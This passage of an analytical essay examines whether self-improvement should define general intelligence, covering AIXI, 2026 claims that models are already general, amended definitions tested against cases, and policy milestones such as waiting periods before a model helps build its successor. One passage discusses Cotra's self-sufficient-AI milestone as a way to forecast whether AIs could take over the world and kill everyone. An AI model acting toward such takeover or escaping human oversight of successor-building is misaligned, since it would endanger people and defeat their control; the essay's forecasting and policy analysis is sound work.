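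AIXI does raise a difficulty about the words "without a fixed limit". In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter imagines a world containing only noughts and crosses. The game has perfect strategies, and nothing in that world could behave more intelligently than a player who uses one. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it would take so much calculation that players could only approach it. The real world is far richer than chess, but Υ still can't exceed Υ(AIXI), so no agent can raise its score without limit.

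Rescaling can remove the upper limit on measured intelligence without changing how agents behave. If I is an agent's intelligence on a scale from 0 to 1, then 1/(1 − I) is 10 when I is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999, and it grows without bound as I approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, because a player at 0.501 is only slightly better than one at 0.5, and a perfect player isn't infinitely better than either.

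The open-ended version can avoid this by requiring every attainable level of skill in every domain instead of a number that grows forever. But a mind that started with the highest skill in every domain would have all those levels without improving. A defender who counts that mind as generally intelligent has accepted that general intelligence depends on skill rather than improvement.

Hutter doubts that people are already close to the upper limit of intelligence, but he can't rule it out. If they were, full access to their own brains would help them little, yet they would be just as general. He also expects agents that fall short of AIXI to improve themselves, because doing so would bring them more reward. So there is reason to expect many capable minds to improve themselves, provided that their goals survive the change, which Salib doubts.

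### Are current models already general?

In February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that AI had already reached general intelligence. They treat people as the standard example of it and a pocket calculator as clearly lacking it. They see no exact threshold between the two, but argue that people judge one another's intelligence by conversation and problem-solving, and can judge machines the same way.

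Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that the four say general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike mind, or superhuman abilities. They sort the evidence into three levels. The first includes ordinary conversation, the second gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the third revolutionary scientific discoveries. They conclude that the best language models have reached the first two levels and that few humans reach the third.

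None of these levels includes self-improvement. The four also deny that intelligence requires autonomy, and compare current models to an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked. Such an oracle could advise people on any subject without ever starting a project of its own, including improving itself. If they are right, early-2026 models are general minds that couldn't build their own successors without people, and self-improvement isn't necessary for general intelligence in either machines or humans.

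Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that people who make this argument mistake good test results for general intelligence. Companies can train models on the tests or very similar material, and the models may then do much worse on slightly different problems in the real world. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that current models lack lasting goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and rely on people to set tasks and correct mistakes.

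Some of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' criticism may already be out of date. They play down AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős because, they argue, the models mostly recombined known techniques and some of the problems were merely obscure. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI has since presented a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which is famous. An internal model generated the proof, and the company used another model to formalise and verify it. The critics' demand for flexibility in unfamiliar situations is still fair, but a model could meet it by learning broadly and reliably, without ever producing a better version of itself.

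Vannacci's *AI and the human mind* (2026) argues that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain their behaviour, so there is no need to infer intelligence. The same mechanism would explain a model writing the code for a better model, so Vannacci would probably not accept self-improvement as evidence of intelligence either.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to asking whether AI has human-level intelligence, because such intelligence is "a complicated grab bag of abilities" and the question may have no simple answer. A test of self-improvement might give a clearer yes or no, but only because it tests something much narrower than what Chen and his co-authors dispute with their critics.

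The argument resumed in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither gave a definition or a test. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

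Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived years ago. He separates how general a system is from how good it is. A calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but could barely put a sentence together. Such a model could not have designed a better one. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who promoted the idea of AGI before companies took it up, doesn't think today's models qualify, because a truly intelligent system would learn much better from much less reading.

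Astra's most relevant result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions. The player has to explore each puzzle, work out the goal and plan how to reach it, much as in Ruthenis's proposed test with an unfamiliar board game. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

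The organisation behind the puzzles warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove a model is an AGI, and Ruthenis also came to doubt that success at a new game proves much. But working out the rules of a puzzle doesn't require a model to change its weights, any more than it requires a person to redesign their brain. To show that Astra isn't generally intelligent, a critic would need to find subjects it can't learn, not just point out that it hasn't rebuilt itself.

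## Amended versions of the definition, and self-improvement as a separate milestone

The LessWrong commenter who proposed the open-ended version conceded that natural selection would "technically be an AGI" under the definition as stated, because it has been producing more capable creatures for billions of years without anyone's help. The commenter therefore added a time limit that the definition had left unstated. A system would count only if it needed no more than a few years to discover the theoretical science that humans, working without supercomputers or AI, would have by the year 3000.

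Natural selection has changed its own workings as well as improving plants and animals. Sexual reproduction evolved, and it lets useful mutations from two family lines combine in one descendant, which can speed up later evolution. This is a reply to defenders who might object that natural selection improves only organisms, not itself. Yet natural selection isn't generally intelligent, because nobody can give it a task such as drawing up a bus timetable. It produced a species that can do this task, but a process doesn't automatically have the abilities of what it produces.

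### Four amendments

This version requires a system to reach the science of the year 3000 within a time limit. The comment dates from 2023, so a system that took three years would have to do science more than 300 times as fast as humanity. Natural selection fails this test, but so does every person and every university. A machine that only matched the pace of all the world's scientists would also fail, because it would take about a thousand years. Nobody knows what the science of the year 3000 will contain, so a tester would need a nearer target.

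If the definition sets no endpoint for self-improvement, the time limit requires only that the next improvement arrive within a few years. That still excludes natural selection, since life took more than a billion years to evolve sexual reproduction, but not the compiler, which improves itself in minutes. Under any time limit, whether a system meets the definition also depends on its hardware.

A second amendment is to forbid human help, as the open-ended version already does. If writing an AI's original code counts as help, no AI can qualify. If only later help counts, the compiler qualifies once someone has written a short script that makes it compile itself automatically. Natural selection also meets the condition, since it ran for billions of years before there were any people, but a child fails it because children can't learn to speak without other people.

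The third amendment requires improvement in every domain. The fourth keeps only half of the definition, so any system that improves itself is generally intelligent, but a system that doesn't may or may not be.

The table applies each amendment to the weak version, which admits the most cases. "Yes" means the case counts as generally intelligent. The stalling system levels off at 120, below the 150 at which general intelligence begins. The team consists of ten narrow programs that can build only Go systems. For the human, changes to the brain's learning machinery count as self-improvement, but study doesn't.

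| Test | Compiler | Stalling system | Go-building team | Human | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How broadly it learns | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Weak version | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weak + next improvement within a few years | Yes | Yes, until it stalls | Yes | No | No |
| Weak + science of the year 3000 within a few years | No | No | No | No | No |
| Weak + no human help after the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
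| Weak + every domain | No | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Weak, as a sufficient condition only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No verdict | Yes |
| Sufficient only + every domain + time limit | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

All five cases are counterexamples to the weak version. The first three amendments add conditions, which can only exclude systems, so none of them can make humans count as generally intelligent. The fourth removes a condition, so it can't exclude the compiler. Natural selection is disputed in the "every domain" row because the answer depends on whether human achievements count as its own.

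The version in the last row produces no errors, but it doesn't apply to any of the five cases. It applies only to a system that quickly improves itself in every domain, and such a system would surely be generally intelligent.

### What "every domain" contributes

That version gives the right verdict mainly because of the words "every domain". Removing them leaves the weak version, which gives five wrong answers. If we instead keep them and drop the requirement of self-improvement, the condition is roughly that a system can become good at things in every domain by whatever means. This still excludes the compiler, the stalling system, the Go-building team and natural selection, and it includes humans, provided "every" isn't quite literal.

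The right answers in the first row came from judging how broadly each case learns, so a defender could object that the comparison is rigged. But the defender relied on the same judgement when amending the definition. The defender added "every domain" because a compiler obviously isn't generally intelligent, and someone who had simply stipulated what "AGI" means would have had no reason to add it.

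"Every" also cannot be taken literally. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning method works best for every problem. They add that a system with limited energy has less for each task as the number of tasks grows. A learner with 1,000 hours to practise can give 100 hours to each of ten subjects, but only 3.6 seconds to each of a million.

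This overstates the difficulty, because the theorem covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, while real subjects overlap. Arithmetic, for example, helps with both chemistry and tax law. But a defender of the definition still has to replace "every domain" with something like "a very wide range of domains", and that phrase is already in the ordinary definition of general intelligence.

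### Definitions without self-improvement

Other definitions start with breadth. For some years, the best known was the one in *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* explains that it rates an AI on how many tasks it can do and how well. The chess computer Deep Blue was strong but narrow, while the early language model GPT-2 was perhaps general but weak. A "competent" AGI matches the median skilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert" AGI matches the 90th percentile. These tasks include planning and judging one's own work. AI research requires both, but so do many other jobs.

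Both scales are continuous, so Todd regards any exact threshold for AGI as arbitrary, though he thinks the human level is a natural choice. The self-improvement definition seemed to offer a more exact threshold until it was amended. Now somebody has to decide how many years count as "a few" and how many domains are enough.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, vision and memory, each weighted at 10%. The tests are adapted from ones psychologists use on people, and a score of 100% means AGI. Two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, scored 27% and 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

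Of the ten abilities, long-term memory comes closest to self-improvement. To do well on it, a system has to remember things like the plot of yesterday's film or a format that a user explained earlier in the week, but it doesn't have to redesign its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the total score can mislead, since an AI that scored 90% overall but zero on memory would have a kind of amnesia.

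This test easily classifies both the human and the compiler correctly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions of AGI, gives it high marks for its tests and for specifying which humans it means. Its main gap concerns autonomy, because it doesn't settle whether performing well when prompted is enough. The open-ended version settles this by requiring progress without help.

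Goldfeder and colleagues would abandon the term "AGI". They argue that humans aren't general either, and that we think we are because we can't see our own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the best chess player ever but plays badly compared with a computer. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

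In place of AGI they propose superhuman adaptable intelligence, which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also do tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. Like the self-improvement definition, this measure gives more weight to the ability to gain skills than to the skills a system already has. But a system that learned every new board game in ten hours, and never got any faster, would be highly adaptable without meeting the recursive version of the self-improvement definition. Conversely, the optimisers that trained one another got better at improving themselves but could never have learned a board game.

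Goldfeder and colleagues say that a useful definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. By their standards, the open-ended version probably isn't feasible if "every domain" is taken literally, and nobody could assess it from a finite record. The weak version is feasible and easy to assess, but it is inconsistent to call a compiler "general". Their own proposal also leaves something unresolved, since people will disagree about which tasks are important.

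### Separating the two milestones

Self-improvement might be more useful as a milestone of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" as an AI that can do all AI research and development by itself and produce markedly more advanced systems. They list it separately from AGI, among several kinds of AI that "can arrive before or after AGI".

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra tries to avoid the term "AGI" because it is easy to water down. In January, Cotra (2026) proposed a different milestone in *Self-sufficient AI*, a population of AIs that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The population includes its chips, power plants and robots. The AIs would have to maintain the power supply, mine quartz pure enough for chips, build new data centres, and find substitutes when materials ran out. Cotra thought this might happen within five years and was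 more likely than not within ten.

These AIs would need very broad abilities, but they wouldn't need to improve themselves. Cotra expects they would train much more capable successors, but leaves this out of the definition to keep the threshold as low as possible. Self-sufficiency wouldn't work as a definition of general intelligence either, because bacteria have been self-sufficient for billions of years. Cotra chose it for forecasting whether AI could take over the world, because AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would soon stop running.

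Whether a population of AIs is self-sufficient also depends on how people use them. If people still build and repair the power plants, the AIs may not be self-sufficient, even if they could have learned to do that work. This dependence is an advantage in a milestone, because a forecaster wants to know what would actually happen if the people were gone, though a similar dependence on file permissions was a fault in the definition of general intelligence.

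In predictions for 2026, also in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave separate probabilities for three milestones by the end of the year:

- 10% for nearly full automation of AI research and development
- 5% for an AI that outperforms the world's leading expert in every domain
- 2.5% for self-sufficient AI

At least half of the 10% must therefore come from cases in which AI research is nearly automated but no AI outperforms every expert by the end of the year. Outperforming every expert is a much higher bar than general intelligence, so these numbers don't show that Cotra expected automated research without generality. But a forecaster can put a probability on automated AI research without deciding what counts as AGI, as Cotra did here.

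Cotra counted research as nearly fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra called that figure "pretty arbitrary", and a later post in Planned Obsolescence replaced the single cut-off with three stages:

- Adequacy is the first point at which AIs can make any progress without people.
- Parity is the first point at which removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people.
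- Supremacy is the first point at which removing the people would speed progress up.

Suppose a laboratory makes 100 units of progress a year. It would make 30 without its people and 20 without its AIs. It has passed parity, because it would lose 70% of its progress without the people and 80% without the AIs. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and AIs make each other more productive. The laboratory is still well short of the earlier threshold, which would require it to make at least 75 units without people.

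Cotra's best guess was that AI agents hadn't yet reached adequacy in AI research but would within a couple of years, then reach parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. Cotra expected AIs to master the physical work of producing and running AI systems only after that, because by then they could learn new skills from far less data. On this forecast, recursive self-improvement leads to greater breadth, as in the argument for the definition. But for several years, AIs would be doing much of AI research and still be unable to run a chip factory.

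### A wait before a model helps build the next

At the end of November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a policy based on this kind of milestone. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei complains that people treat recursive self-improvement as all-or-nothing when it is a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, each model would build its successor without any human involvement or understanding.

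Amodei proposes a waiting period to draw a line between these extremes. A company that trains a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said the delay could grow over time.

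To apply this rule, an inspector needs to know whether the model is much more capable than its predecessors and whether the company is using it to improve later ones. The inspector doesn't have to decide whether it is generally intelligent. The rule would cover a model that excelled at AI research even if it couldn't learn tax law, but not a broadly capable model that only gave tax advice. The LessWrong commenter recommended the self-improvement definition because the threshold matters for policy, but governments can regulate the building of successors without calling self-improvement general intelligence.

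The wait may not slow progress much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Lifland, also at the project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. These estimates aren't independent, since they come from the same group's modelling, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

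Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer of a 14-day wait inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that self-improvement runs through six more generations of Claude. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits would add only 84 days. This is a good reason to want a longer wait, but it doesn't count against using successor-building as the threshold.

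In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests a rule under which a company would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of a model's weights, then wait a fixed number of days before using the model internally for anything except safety testing. The company could keep training the same weights during the wait, and that training can make a model much better. The rule would therefore restrict what a model does for AI research without restricting every improvement to the model itself.

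Whether the rule applies also depends on which earlier model a new one is compared with. Suppose the rule covers any gain of at least 10 points on some capability score, and a company with an approved model at 150 trains new ones at 154, 158 and 162. If the auditor compares each model with the one just before it, every gain is 4 points and the rule never applies. annawang proposes comparing each model with the last one to complete its wait, so the rule would cover the model at 162.

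### Why this milestone is hard to measure

The auditor still needs a score, which brings back the dispute over perplexity. OpenAI's o3 was too small an advance on GPT-4o for the rule to cover it if the score is perplexity, but the rule probably would cover it if the score is the capabilities index. Kaplan was considering perplexity for a similar purpose, to help avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. A ranking of models is easier to agree on than a definition of general intelligence, but the rule also needs a threshold for a "significant" gain.

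It is also hard to say which of an agent's tasks improve future models. Designing a new training method clearly does. Fixing a fault in a data centre's cooling system or writing a test to catch dangerous behaviour may also help, but a rule that covered everything useful to an AI company would stop the company from using the model at all.

One could instead track how much of the research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish this share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power. *From AGI to ASI* also recommends tracking the automation of AI research, because nobody knows when bottlenecks will begin to slow it. These figures would be useful, but AI's share of the work doesn't show whether people are still necessary. If AI can do all but one of a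 project's 100 steps, its share is 99%, but the project still stops without people. In another project, AI's share might be only 50% because people do half the steps, even though AI could do those steps just as well and the project could continue without people.

Cotra's stages measure more directly whether people are still needed, but only an experiment could show whether a stage has been reached, and no company will send its researchers home to find out whether the agents are barely adequate. A brief trial wouldn't settle the question for AI research anyway. Cotra estimates that agents working alone would get stuck within weeks, so they might still look capable after a few days. Cotra expects a similar ambiguous period before self-sufficiency, when people still do a few tasks and nobody is sure how replaceable they are.
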